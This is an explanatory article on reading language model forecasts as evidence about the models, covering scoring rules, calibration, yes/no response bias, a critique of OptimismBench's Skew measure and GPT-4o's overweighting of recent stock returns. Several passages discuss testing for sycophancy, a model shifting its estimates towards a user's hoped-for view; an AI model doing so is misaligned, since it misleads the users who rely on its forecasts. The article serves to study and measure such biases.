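# Reading language model forecasts as evidence about the model

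## What a forecast can show about the model that made it

A language model forecast is a probability, date or quantity that a language model states for an outcome not given in its prompt (the text a person sends it). Language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn to predict text from very large collections of writing, and they will give a probability for almost any future event when asked. Most research on these forecasts measures how well models predict the world. Some research uses the errors to study the model itself, for instance to find out whether it leans towards good news or one political party. That inference needs care because much besides the model's own leanings affects its forecasts.

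Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a parliament will pass a housing bill by the end of June, and the parliament does not pass it. We cannot tell from the 70% alone which of several explanations is right. The evidence in May may have favoured the bill, in which case 70% was a sound forecast of an event that happened to fail. The model may have lacked relevant news, for example because the bill's sponsor resigned after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Newspapers may also write more about bills that pass than about bills that expire in committee, and a model could learn an inflated rate of passage from that text. Post-training, the later training on examples, ratings or rewards that turns a base model (one trained only to predict text) into an assistant, could push the number up if raters like confident or encouraging answers.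 The wording of the question may matter too, since a model that tends to say yes would give too high a number to both "Will the bill pass?" and "Will the bill fail?"

### Eliciting and scoring a forecast

To elicit a forecast, a researcher gives the model a question, the rules for resolving it as yes or no, often some background, and a request for a probability. A program then extracts the number from the reply. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes the usual convention, in which "I estimate a 20% chance" becomes 0.2. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a running test that Karger, Chen and colleagues introduced in *ForecastBench* (2024). It includes only questions that are still unresolved when the models answer, to guard against lookahead leakage, in which a model has already learned the outcome in training. Half the questions in each round come from prediction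 markets and forecasting platforms ("Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?"), and a program generates the other half from data series such as counts of riots or inflation rates. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger (October 2025), the prompt either asks for the probability straight away or has the model write out its reasoning first. For the data questions, it also includes the current value of the series.

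Part of what looks like a model's confidence may come from how researchers calculate it. In *Introducing FORECAST*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tried asking models to state their confidence in words, but most of the models, which were small and old by current standards, gave few usable numbers. The researchers instead computed confidence from the probabilities that each model assigned to its own output. They then combined the same ten outputs of one model, Llama-7B, in five ways. The share of correct yes/no answers ranged only from 0.56 to 0.58, but the error score for confidence ranged from 0.29 to 0.62.

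The signed error of a forecast is the stated probability minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For the failed bill, the error is 0.70 − 0 = +0.70. If the bill had passed, it would have been 0.70 − 1 = −0.30. A positive average error over many questions means that the probabilities were too high overall, and a negative average means that they were too low.

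The Brier score squares the same difference, giving (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is the outcome. Lower scores are better. The failed bill scores 0.49, a passed bill would have scored 0.09, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 each time. The rule rewards honest reporting. If the bill really has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while a forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Because squaring removes the sign, a Brier score can't show whether a model's forecasts are too high or too low. ForecastBench now publishes a rescaled version called the Brier Index. Epoch AI explains that 100% on this index is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

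A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is defined only for sets of predictions, and *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) builds its account of probability on this point. To measure calibration, researchers sort forecasts into bins (*Future-as-Label* (2026) uses ten) and compare each bin's average forecast with the share of events that occurred. Suppose a model gives 70% to 60 events, of which 36 happen, and 20% to 40 events, of which 12 happen. The frequencies are 60% and 30%, so each group is off by ten points and the average calibration error is 0.10. The mean signed error is only +0.02, because the forecasts were too high for the first group and too low for the second, and these errors mostly cancel. Even perfect calibration doesn't show that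 a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster who knew only that 48 of these 100 events would happen, and answered 48% every time, would be perfectly calibrated.

### From one miss to a pattern

A well-calibrated forecaster who says 70% should miss 30% of the time, so one miss is weak evidence of a fault. A forecaster who runs 12 points too high would miss 42% of the time, because events given 70% would happen only 58% of the time. Someone who initially thought a forecaster was equally likely to be either kind should, after one miss, raise the probability that it is the biased kind from 50% to about 58%.

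In an invented example, a model's forecasts on 100 independent questions average 0.52, and 40 of the events occur. The mean signed error is 0.52 − 0.40 = +0.12. If the forecasts were calibrated, the standard error of this average would be about √(0.52 × 0.48 / 100) ≈ 0.05, or slightly less if the individual forecasts vary. The observed error is 2.4 times as large. Chance alone would produce an error at least this large, in either direction, about once in sixty tries. If every forecast was exactly 0.52, the result is about eighteen times as likely to come from a forecaster who runs 12 percentage points too high as from a calibrated one.

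This calculation relies heavily on the questions being independent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of questions asked in 2023 about American politics in 2025. Most of the answers depend on who won the 2024 election, so a forecaster who bets on one winner will be right or wrong about most of them together. An average correlation of only 0.05 between the outcomes raises the standard error for the 100 questions from 0.05 to about 0.12, so a mean signed error of +0.12 would be unsurprising.

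Even with real independence, the choice of questions could still be the cause. To avoid waiting for outcomes, researchers often write questions from old news reports. As Paleka and colleagues point out, the news is more likely to cover events that happened than events that didn't. Some researchers compensate by altering details of real events to create questions whose answer is no. If the 100 questions describe 40 real events and 60 altered ones, and the model cannot tell them apart, then exactly 40 events occur because the question writer chose that mix, and the mean signed error of +0.12 reflects that choice. With 60 real events and 40 altered ones, the same forecasts would have a mean signed error of −0.08, and the model would look pessimistic.

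Resolution dates can also bias the selection of questions. Paleka and colleagues found a question on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 in a data set of questions that had resolved by January 2024. The question could have resolved by then only if the war had already started, so its answer had to be yes. They estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in that data set resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of another data set is trivial to forecast for a similar reason. Ten thousand independent questions from the same source would shrink the standard error to 0.005 but would not reduce the selection bias.

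### Comparisons that isolate the model's part

Researchers can avoid much of this by comparing two sets of forecasts on the same questions. If f₁ and f₂ are forecasts of the same event, with outcome o, the difference in their signed errors is (f₁ − o) − (f₂ − o) = f₁ − f₂. The outcome cancels, so the average difference doesn't depend on luck in how events turned out or on whether most questions resolved yes or no. It may still depend on which topics the questions cover.

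Rewording a question holds more constant than other comparisons do, because the model, its training, the evidence and the event all stay the same. Suppose a model averages 0.52 when asked whether events will happen and 0.60 when asked whether those events will fail to happen. Exactly one of the two must come true each time, so the averages should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.12. Missing news or an odd choice of questions can't produce the extra 0.12, which leaves the model's response to the wording as the explanation. The two versions must be exact opposites with the same deadline, and the researcher needs repeated answers because a model may give different numbers for an identical prompt. One test in *Future-as-Label* takes the median of seven independent forecasts. ForecastBench offers a related check. For half of its original 1,000 questions, Karger and colleagues paired two events and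 asked for the probability of each of the four combinations (both, neither, or either one without the other), which must add up to 1.

A researcher who suspects that post-training has affected a model's forecasts can put the same questions to the base model and the post-trained version. Both learned from the same original text, so that text alone cannot explain a difference between them. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares Mistral-7B at three stages: the base model, the model after further training on example answers, and the model after additional training to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. The paper's explanation is that predicting text and imitating examples both use a training penalty that, like the Brier score, is lowest for the true probabilities, whereas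 preference training does not. These tests used questions with known answers, so they show that post-training can disturb calibration, but not that it does so for forecasts.

On real forecasting questions, Yuan and colleagues found that post-training reduced the confidence error of OLMo-7B from 0.82 to 0.38, and that of its successor, OLMo-2-7B, from 0.44 to 0.41. They used a modified Brier score that measures distance from a confidence level derived from human forecasts on the platform Metaculus, rather than from the outcome. They warn that the gains may not be statistically robust, with 188 questions for the older pair of models and 145 for the newer. The post-trained models also received an extra line of instruction, so the comparison is not quite like for like. The older base model got only 21% of yes/no questions right, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it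 often failed to answer in a usable form. A better grasp of the answer format could account for much of OLMo-7B's improvement.

Asking different models the same questions tests whether a pattern is specific to one of them. Karger and colleagues ran 17 models on their first set. If 16 models averaged 0.41 on the invented questions above and one averaged 0.52, the question writer's choices would not explain the difference. The one model's training text, cutoff, size or post-training might, but this comparison cannot show which, because models from different companies differ in all four. If all 17 averaged 0.52, the cause could be either an unusual set of questions or something the models share.

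The remaining method is to keep the model and the question fixed and change one item in the prompt. ForecastBench runs a selection of models on identical questions with and without the prediction market price. *The Copier Line* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus, compared 2,916 matched pairs from 30 such runs. Adding the price raised the score by a median of 15.66 points on the Brier Index, and 29 of the 30 runs improved. The models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% to every question, and 68.1 with it, still short of the 70.93 they would have earned by repeating the price. Since only the prompt changed, the gain must come from the price. Adding a user's opinion instead of a price can test for sycophancy, which means moving further towards a user's view than the evidence in that view warrants.

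A forecast can also reveal less about the model when the prompt includes the market price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts, and 26 of 122 matched the price exactly. Any bias in those forecasts would mostly come from the market.

Comparisons like these justify saying that a model has a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to answer in a certain way across many questions and wordings. The invented +0.12 would not be enough on its own, since it comes from one set of questions in one wording. Belief, in a similarly thin sense that implies nothing about consciousness, means a probability that a model both states consistently and acts on. A model meets that standard for the housing bill if it gives the bill a 70% chance in several wordings and, in a betting task, pays 60 cents but refuses to pay 80 for a ticket worth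 a dollar if the bill passes.

### How accurate model forecasters are in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as expert humans on standard questions. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from that group. Testing for equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values mean that the data cannot rule out equal accuracy, but they do not demonstrate it. On market questions, Cassi's system scored 76.6 on the Brier Index and the superforecasters scored 75.6, according to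 Dominus's figures for August.

The human forecasts in the comparison are old. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that sells human forecasts, objects that the superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to update. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, and it has announced a new round of human forecasts. But a contest with current human forecasts had a similar result. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1, ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every individual bot.

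Many of the top entries are poor subjects for studying a single model. Cassi's system, for example, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final number, so an error could come from any of these steps. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

A model can also be accurate overall and still make a consistent error on one subject. Alexander observes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One such miss could be bad luck, but repeated misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. Because humans and models made the same error, however, it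 is not evidence of a quirk in any one model.

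## Optimism and the habit of saying yes

A model's forecasts may run too high because the model is optimistic or because it favours the answer yes. These causes are hard to tell apart when the questions ask about welcome events, such as whether a drug trial will succeed, because both raise the forecast. On a question about an unwelcome event, such as "Will there be a recession next year?", optimism makes the forecast too low, while favouring yes makes it too high. A tendency to favour one kind of answer regardless of the question's content is called a response bias. Researchers usually look for it by pairing each question with a reversed or altered version.

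### Yes and no on paired questions

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, ran such a test on predictions about science. They collected 4,760 results published between January 2024 and March 2026, mostly in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and had a language model turn them into questions. The original version of each question asks whether the published result will be achieved by a certain date, so the right answer is yes. The altered version changes a threshold or condition, and its right answer is meant to be no. One pair is about a type of drug that acts on the same receptor as morphine. The original asks whether research will show by December 2025 that these drugs strengthen pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without adding to the effects on breathing and the heart. The altered version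 asks whether research will show that they leave the pain relief unchanged. GPT-5.4 got both wrong, answering no to the original and yes to the altered version.

The researchers' bias index is a model's accuracy on the original questions minus its accuracy on the altered ones. The correct answer is yes to every original and no to every altered version, so the index equals the share of yes answers to the originals, plus the share of yes answers to the altered versions, minus 1. A model that always answers yes scores +1, and one that always answers no scores −1. The index was about −0.6 for GPT-4o and the small open model GPT-OSS-20B, −0.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, roughly zero for DeepSeek R1, +0.2 for GPT-5.4 and +0.8 for Llama 3.3.

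The models differed far less in their ability to tell real results from altered ones. Llama 3.3 answered yes to 93.2% of the originals and would have looked like an outstanding forecaster if tested only on those, but it also answered yes to 90.8% of the altered versions. For GPT-5.4 the shares were 63.5% and 60.3%, and GPT-OSS-20B answered yes slightly more often to the altered versions (22.4%) than to the originals (17.6%). All six models had an average accuracy across originals and altered versions of between 47.6% and 51.6%, about as good as tossing a coin.

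A weakness of the index is that the two versions are not opposites. Both can be false, and a forecaster who knows nothing about a narrow scientific claim may sensibly answer no to each, so an index of −0.6 could reflect reasonable scepticism. GPT-5.4 gave a reason of this kind for its no in the morphine example, citing the claim's novelty and narrowness. Both versions can also be true, because the validation step checked only that the source paper didn't support the altered claim, and another laboratory might have shown it. The questions cannot explain why the models differ so much, though, because all six were asked the same questions. Llama 3.3 either favours answering yes or expects nearly any proposed result to come true, and only a question with an exact opposite could distinguish those explanations.

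*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compares wordings more directly, using legal texts rather than forecasts. Acquiescence is the tendency of survey respondents to agree with a statement whatever it says. Braun gave five models nine classification tasks in English, German and Polish and worded each question five ways. The neutral wording offers two options, such as "Valid" or "Void" for a contract clause. The other four are yes/no questions: is the clause valid, do you agree that it is, don't you agree that it is, and do you disagree that it is? In English, the plain yes/no question produced between 31% and 203% more answers equivalent to the second option than the neutral wording did. Braun also reports that four of the five models gave more "no" answers to the "disagree" question, where "no" means the first option. He concludes that models favour the word "no" regardless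 of what it means, at least in English. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

Braun's published counts support this conclusion less well than they seem to. For the "disagree" question, he compares the number of "no" answers with the number of second-option answers under the neutral wording. But "no" to this question stands for the first option, so the proper comparison is with first-option answers. GPT-4o answered "no" 1,476 times out of 3,394, which is 17% more than its 1,265 second-option answers but 31% fewer than its 2,129 first-option answers. On the proper comparison, all five models gave fewer "no" answers than expected. Since agreeing and disagreeing are opposites, the shares of "yes" answers to the "agree" and "disagree" questions should sum to 1. They sum to between 1.20 and 1.30 for four of the models, a lean towards yes, and to 0.98 for GPT-4o. In all the English results,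 the second option gained ground when Braun dropped the neutral wording. The neutral wording always listed the first option first, so a preference for whichever option comes first could account for much of the effect.

Newer work gives better evidence of a lean towards no. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, asked eight recent models about short moral stories in six languages, with questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and the same question with "right". The models leaned towards no in all 48 combinations of model and language. On average, the shares of yes answers to the two questions added up to about 0.78 instead of 1, a lean of −0.11 on the paper's scale, which halves the sum used above. Some of this shortfall may be legitimate, because an act can be neither right nor wrong. Negative questions need care because the opening yes or no can conflict with the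 rest of the sentence. When yes and no were read by a fixed rule, this happened in 31.3% of replies to questions like "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", compared with 3.3% for plain questions.

Even a balanced pair of questions can miss a model's response bias. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Huang varied the wording, the order of the options and their labels across 1.35 million answers to moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning strongly favoured the word no, scoring −0.70 on a scale from −1 to +1. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, passed the usual reversal test with a score of −0.08. But when Huang replaced yes and no with the letters A and B, the model favoured whichever letter stood for the affirmative verdict, scoring +0.42. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) likewise found that some models strongly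 favoured yes and others no. No single correction would suit every model and answer format, so response bias needs to be measured separately for each combination.

### Low probabilities that looked like skill

Response bias also affects numerical probabilities, and it can make a weak forecaster look strong. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) compared PaLM 2, a Google model now long out of date, with an internal market where more than 2,000 Google employees traded a play currency on future events. The comparison used 78 events that were open on August 1, 2022, just after the model's training text ended. When simply asked for a probability, PaLM 2 had a Brier score of 0.122, better than the market's 0.133. More elaborate prompts, which told the model to use base rates, break an event into steps or consult news headlines, all scored worse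 than the simple request.

Most of the events did not happen, so a forecaster who gives everything a low probability will score well. On the events that did not happen, PaLM 2 scored 0.050 and the market 0.090, where lower is better. On the events that did happen, PaLM 2 scored 0.341 and the market 0.259. When the researchers gave the two groups equal weight, the market did better, with 0.175 against PaLM 2's 0.196.

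Pratt and colleagues then reversed every event, so that "Candidate A becomes president" became "Candidate A does not become president". PaLM 2 gave the original events an average probability of 25% and the reversed events about 60%. These added up to 86% instead of 100%, so the model was giving low probabilities to whatever it was asked about. Asking for a written reason before the number raised the probabilities. They suggest that this is why the elaborate prompts did worse, since higher probabilities lowered the score on a set where most answers were no.

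The direction of such a bias can depend on how researchers extract the probability. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked models whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. They added the two probabilities of yes, subtracted 1, and treated a positive average as a bias toward yes. Over 480 pairs of questions, Qwen3.8-27B averaged −0.264 when they calculated the probabilities from how likely it was to produce yes or no as the next word. When the same model wrote out its probabilities for the same questions, the average was +0.054.

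### How OptimismBench measures optimism

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) instead use a sum of this kind to measure whether models favour good outcomes over bad ones. They wrote 60 short scenarios about everyday life, study, business, work projects, public policy and health habits. In one, a student has attended most classes before a final exam but finds some topics less familiar. The model estimates the probability that the student passes and, in a separate request, the probability that the student does not pass. The scenarios contain no dates, named people or statistics, and a reasonable estimate for each should lie between 20% and 80%. They have no actual outcomes to check the answers against. Cho and Koshiyama instruct the model to give a whole number from 0 to 100 and to ignore whether the outcome would be good or bad.

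The researchers call their score Skew and define it for each scenario as

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

They average it over the scenarios and interpret a positive score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. They ran each question five to ten times on 16 models from eight companies. Fourteen models had positive scores, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative scores. All 16 scores differed from zero by more than chance would explain.

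As a control, the researchers added 15 items that state the probability or make it easy to calculate, such as a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants or the chance of drawing a heart from a pack of cards. Every model gave the right figures, and Skew was zero. The models can therefore handle the scale and the subtraction, and non-zero scores appear only when a model has to estimate a probability itself.

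Ordinary randomness is also an unlikely cause. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) reports that people's noisy estimates for two events, exactly one of which must happen, still add up to 100% on average because the errors cancel. An average total that stays away from 100% across many scenarios and repeated runs therefore needs a systematic explanation. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found systematic departures from the rules of probability in older models. Such departures are not inevitable, since *Latent Coherence* (2026) reports that two of seven frontier models were consistent to within about two percentage points on a related test.

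### Why Skew does not measure optimism

Removing the brackets from the formula gives

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

Li and colleagues and Pratt and colleagues treat this same sum, on a 100-point scale, as a response bias. The bias is zero whenever the two answers add up to 100, however optimistic or pessimistic they are. A model that gives every student a 90% chance of passing and a 10% chance of failing scores 0, as does one that answers 10% and 90%.

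Cho and Koshiyama describe human optimism as overestimating good outcomes and underestimating bad ones. In their formula, however, overestimating success raises the Skew score but underestimating failure lowers it. Their abstract gives the example of a model that rates a startup's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%. The model's Skew is 70 + 15 − 100 = −15, which counts as pessimistic, though most people would call those estimates hopeful.

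The appendix confirms that the formula is printed correctly and that the researchers did not reverse the failure answers before using them. In its worked example, GPT-5.4 answers 72% for passing the exam and 20% for not passing. The score is 72 − (100 − 20) = −8, and the response is described there as pessimistic. The appendix also gives the average success and failure answers for each of six models, measured from 50. The two figures add up to the model's published score, apart from rounding. The last column below, which is not in the paper, is the success figure minus the failure figure.

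| Model | Success answer minus 50 | Failure answer minus 50 | Skew | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +7.3 | +5.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.2 | +5.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.2 | +6.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | +3.8 | +1.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | −1.9 | +5.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −6.6 | −1.1 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

The last two columns help separate a model's tilt towards good outcomes from a general tendency to give high numbers to whatever the question names. Let e be the probability of success that the evidence supports, v the tilt, and r the general tendency. The success answer is then e + v + r, and the failure answer is (100 − e) − v + r. Skew is their sum minus 100, which equals 2r and so doesn't depend on the tilt. The success answer minus the failure answer is 2e + 2v − 100, which doesn't depend on the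 general tendency. This difference still depends on e, which nobody knows for these scenarios. But e is the same for every model given the same scenarios, so if the difference is larger for one model than another, the two models differ in their tilt, or at least in how they interpret the evidence.

This comparison changes the ranking. The paper counts Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 as optimistic because their failure answers are too high to be consistent with their success answers. By the difference, they are the two least optimistic models in the table, slightly below Sonnet 4.6, which the paper labels pessimistic. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest Skew of the six, but its average answers were about 57% for success and 56% for failure. Cho and Koshiyama attribute its score to "joint inflation" rather than directional optimism, but their headline count still includes it among the fourteen optimists.

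Sonnet's forecasts are still less optimistic than GPT-5.4-mini's. Its difference is 7 points lower, which becomes 3.5 points of probability when both answers are combined into one estimate of success (about 47% for Sonnet and 51% for GPT-5.4-mini). The gap in Skew between the two models is almost 21 points.

These differences are rough because they come from a smaller run with five repetitions and have no margins of error. Elsewhere the paper gives +6.7 and +6.4 for GPT-5.4-mini, which would shrink its difference from 1.5 to 0.3. Also, the good outcome is normally the plain statement ("passes the exam") and the bad outcome the one containing "not", so a model that underrates statements containing "not" would look optimistic by this measure. Scenarios where the bad event has the plain wording, such as "the pipe bursts" and "the pipe does not burst", would separate optimism from trouble with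 negation.

Testing whether models are all too hopeful or all too gloomy requires questions with known outcomes, because comparing models with each other can't reveal a bias they share. Models have tended to be optimistic in stock forecasts, and three models had a positive signed error on Metaculus questions, meaning their probabilities were too high on average. That error indicates optimism only if the events were good ones, since a habit of saying yes would also produce it.

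### Which of the paper's conclusions survive

The scores show that fourteen models gave totals above 100 and two gave totals below 100, not that fourteen are optimists and two are pessimists. This is still a finding about the models, and there is good evidence that it is stable. Differences between models account for 35% to 39% of the variation in Skew, depending on the analysis, while the subject of the scenario accounts for less than 4%. In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, scores varied by 7.2 points between models in the same language but by only 1.5 points between languages for the same model. Sonnet 4.6, for example, stayed between −7.7 and −9.1 in all six. The excess or shortfall is therefore a good candidate for a disposition, though towards inconsistency rather than optimism.

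Cho and Koshiyama also report that smaller models are more optimistic than larger ones from the same company, except at Mistral. The differences in the table partly support this. GPT-5.4-mini is 2.8 points more hopeful than GPT-5.4, and Gemini Flash 3 is 10.1 points more hopeful than Gemini Pro 3.1. The paper puts most weight on the contrast between Anthropic's models, where the small Haiku 4.5 has a positive score and the larger two have negative scores. But when measured by the difference, Haiku is 1.1 points less hopeful than Sonnet, so that contrast disappears. The table has no figures for Opus 4.6.

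The comparison of eleven base models with their post-trained versions is more reliable, because the two models in each pair differ in little besides post-training.

| Model | Skew before post-training | Skew after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
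| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the total of the success and failure answers in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training made Llama models more optimistic and reduced the bias in Qwen models. But Skew measures only this total, so we can't tell whether either family became more hopeful without the separate success and failure answers for each pair.

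The word "reduced" is a poor fit for Qwen because the 1.7B and 4B models ended up further from zero than they began. Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were positive both before and after post-training, so post-training does not always set the sign, contrary to the paper's claim. The smallest Llama model moved from −33.7 to +7.3. The paper counts this as amplified optimism, but the change brought the model's answers much closer to consistency.

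Some of the change may come from the format. Base models aren't trained to follow instructions, and the prompt was about 1,000 tokens long and required a strict answer format. The two largest Llama base models gave usable answers only 58% to 63% of the time, and the Mistral base model only 11% of the time, so the Mistral pair is weak evidence. The other Llama and Qwen base models answered properly in at least 91% of cases and still moved in the directions shown, so format probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Models in one family also share much of their post-training, so five Qwen pairs are weaker evidence than five independent experiments. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Qwen's training rewarded truthfulness more heavily and Llama's rewarded helpfulness, but they present this as an untested hypothesis.

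### The warning, the other tasks and the test for sycophancy

Cho and Koshiyama tested whether a simple instruction could remove the bias. They warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and told it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. They compare this drop of about 3.6 points with the model's Skew of +10.0 and conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the bias.

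But a model that followed the warning properly would lower its success estimates and raise its failure estimates. If it moved both by ten points, its Skew would not change, so a persistent Skew cannot show that optimism persisted. The comparison between 3.6 and 10.0 is also doubtful, because a drop of 3.6 points in the answers to both questions would lower Skew by 7.2. The experiment does show that a warning about optimism can lower a model's estimates, which is some evidence that instructions affect how high its estimates are.

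The same problem affects another of the paper's robustness checks, which added a sentence of good or bad news to each scenario, such as a startup keeping several customers through multiple contracts. Good news raised estimates by 13 to 15 points and bad news lowered them by 7 to 10, but GPT-5.4's Skew stayed positive and Sonnet's stayed negative. In a consistent model, good news raises the success answer and lowers the failure answer by the same amount, and bad news does the reverse, so neither should change their total.

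In a smaller experiment with seven models and ten scenarios, the researchers applied the formula to other tasks. When models rated how strongly they would recommend an action and its alternative, six of the seven had negative scores, from −13.2 to −69.6. When the task was about the significance of opportunities and risks, all seven had positive scores, from +16.2 to +42.3. The researchers describe the negative scores as caution and the positive scores as optimism, and warn that a model's bias can change direction with the task.

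The warning is sound, but the labels don't fit these scores either. A cautious adviser might rate opening an online shop at 20 and waiting at 80, for a score of zero. Llama 3.3-70B's −69.6 means that its two ratings added up to only about 30, so it recommended neither course strongly. That can be reasonable, because the options are not always opposites. In one scenario a council can approve a plan for bike lanes or shelve it for further study, and a sensible adviser might prefer to amend it. Ratings of opportunities and risks have even less reason to add up to 100. A risky venture with a large possible payoff could deserve 80 for each, which would give a score of +60 without any optimism. The appendix prompt for this task also differs from the main text's description. It asks the model to list three factors and mark each as positive, negative or neutral, with no ratings from 0 to 100.

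Cho and Koshiyama also tried to rule out sycophancy. They changed the subject of the scenarios from "a person" to "you" or to a close friend who asks for advice. This made less than two points of difference for the two models they tested, and they concluded that the bias was not sycophantic.

None of these versions gives the model a user's view to move towards. In "You are in this situation", "you" refers to the model, and "your friend" is the model's friend, so neither wording reveals what the user hopes or believes. If the two-point limit refers to Skew, the test would also miss real flattery, because a flattering model would raise its estimate of the chance that the friend passes the exam and lower its estimate of the chance that the friend fails, leaving the total unchanged. A proper test would keep the scenario fixed, have one user predict a pass and another a fail, and compare the model's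 answers to each question separately.

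## Too much weight on recent data and news

Forecasters often expect a recent trend to continue further than it does. Economists call this extrapolation, and they study it with a simple series in which each value is a fixed multiple of the last one plus random noise:

x(t+1) = ρx(t) + noise.

The number ρ (rho) is the persistence of the series. At ρ = 0 the latest value doesn't help predict the next one, and at ρ = 1 the latest value is the best forecast. If ρ is 0.3 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 0.3 × 50 = 15. A forecaster who acts as if ρ were 0.8 predicts 40, which is 25 too high on average. After a value of −50, the same forecaster predicts −40, which is 25 too low. These errors cancel over time, so the mean signed error would be about zero despite the fault. Plotting the forecasts against the latest values shows the fault, because the slope of the line, called the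 perceived ρ, is 0.8 instead of 0.3.

### How GPT-4o ranks stocks

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the weekly returns (percentage gains or losses) of ten stocks over 12 weeks and asked it to rank them by their return in the following week. They repeated this for 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people had competed at the same task in 2016 and 2017. They left company names out of the prompts to make it harder for the model to recall what happened. In the December 2025 revision, they estimate how much one extra percentage point of return in each past week moved a stock up the rankings, and how much it changed the stock's actual return in the following week.

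| Past week | GPT-4o's ranking (places) | People's ranking (places) | Actual next return (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | +0.39 | +0.13 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| One earlier | +0.03 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Two earlier | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| Three earlier | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.03 | −0.03 |

GPT-4o gave the latest week about 13 times the weight of the week before. It ranked stocks in nearly the same order as last week's. A stock one place higher in last week's order was, on average, 0.91 places higher in GPT-4o's ranking, compared with 0.30 places in people's. A separate test on 2024 stock returns, which came after the model's training ended, produced much the same weights as one on 2023 returns, so lookahead leakage is an unlikely cause.

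Chen and colleagues call this reliance counterproductive because short-term returns tend to reverse. In their data, however, the reversals followed returns from two to four weeks back, and the latest week's return had no detectable relation to the next week's. GPT-4o therefore relied mainly on a number that was nearly useless for forecasting but not clearly misleading.

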